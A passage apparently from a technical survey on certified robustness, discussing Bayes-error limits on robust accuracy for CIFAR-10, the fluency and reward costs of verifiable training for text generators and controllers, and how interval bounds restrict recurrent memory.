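For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and Sun estimate the limit at 67.49%, only about three points above the best network on Kaulen and colleagues' fronts. This estimate is much less certain. Nobody knows the true distribution of the photographs, so Zhang and Sun approximate it by placing a smooth bump around each known image, and the width of the bumps affects how far the classes overlap. The adversarially trained network in *CTBENCH* withstood attacks on 72.41% of images, which is above the limit, though the attack may have missed some weaknesses. A network from the 2026 verification competition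 has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with a further 6.58% of images undecided. If a quarter of those are robust, the estimated limit is too low.

Some researchers object that the classes in real datasets are well separated. Zhang and Sun reply that when several people relabelled CIFAR-10, they disagreed on more than a third of the images. Those images are ambiguous to people, but they may still be far, pixel by pixel, from images of another class. Overlap also doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. In the example with cats and dogs, the threshold at 0 is best for both measures.

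A weaker robustness requirement would reduce the lower limit on error. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies classifiers that must be right with high probability across a neighbourhood, instead of everywhere in it, and finds that their limit matches that of strict robustness in a much smaller neighbourhood.

### Reward, memory and fluency

Temporal rules can make a text generator less fluent. Results from Dathathri's Shakespeare model roughly separate the effect of the rule from that of certified training. Training on random phrases eliminated repetition and raised perplexity by 21 points, so the rule itself accounts for at most that much. Certified training raised perplexity by another 54 points and made the proof faster, but did not improve behaviour on the tested phrases. As with images, tight bounds seem to hurt performance more than the rule does,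 though each figure comes from a single setting and tuning might narrow the gap.

The lane-following controller lost 44% of its reward, and nobody can yet say how much of that loss came from driving safely and how much from training the controller to be verifiable. Safe driving may be slower, or the training may have ruled out fast controllers that were also safe. Separating the two effects would require knowing the highest reward a controller can earn while staying safe for 80 steps, whether or not a verifier can prove that it is safe.

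Training a recurrent model to be verifiable can shorten its memory. A simple example is a single memory value that follows h_t = g·h_{t−1} + x_t, where each input is uncertain by e. The uncertainty in h approaches e/(1 − g), which is 5e for g = 0.8 and 100e for g = 0.99. After 50 steps, an input keeps 61% of its weight with g = 0.99 but only about 0.001% with g = 0.8. If the specification limits how far h may vary, g has to be smaller, so the model loses earlier inputs sooner. Interval bound propagation (IBP) already computes the exact range of h in this example, so a better verifier would not allow a larger g.

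Requiring tight bounds further restricts what the network can remember. A linear layer avoids the wrapping effect if each coordinate evolves separately with a nonnegative multiplier, but such a coordinate can't alternate between positive and negative on its own. It can't track whether the current step is odd or even, as a coordinate with a multiplier of −1 easily could.

The approximation theorem is also less reassuring over time than for a single image, because it guarantees nearly exact boxes only for one pass through a network. In the rotating recurrence, IBP's box is exact for any single step but still grows over time. A recurrent model or controller may therefore need to learn different dynamics, even if each step is easy to bound.

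The temporal experiments in the earlier sections do not include a Pareto front like those for images, and most compare only one setting per method. SPoRt comes closest, because Cloete and colleagues varied the limit on the controller's changes and reported both its speed and the bound on violations, but only for one training method. Kaulen and colleagues studied only images and caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of data.

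A comparable study of a controller would fix the formula, the horizon, the starting region and the verifier's time limit. It would then vary the weight on the certified loss, the target margin and the training radius, and plot reward against the share of starting states with a proof. Training Dathathri's cleaning robot hundreds of times would take little compute, but the robot would need a stricter rule, such as a shorter charging deadline, because its certified controllers already had proofs for every cell.
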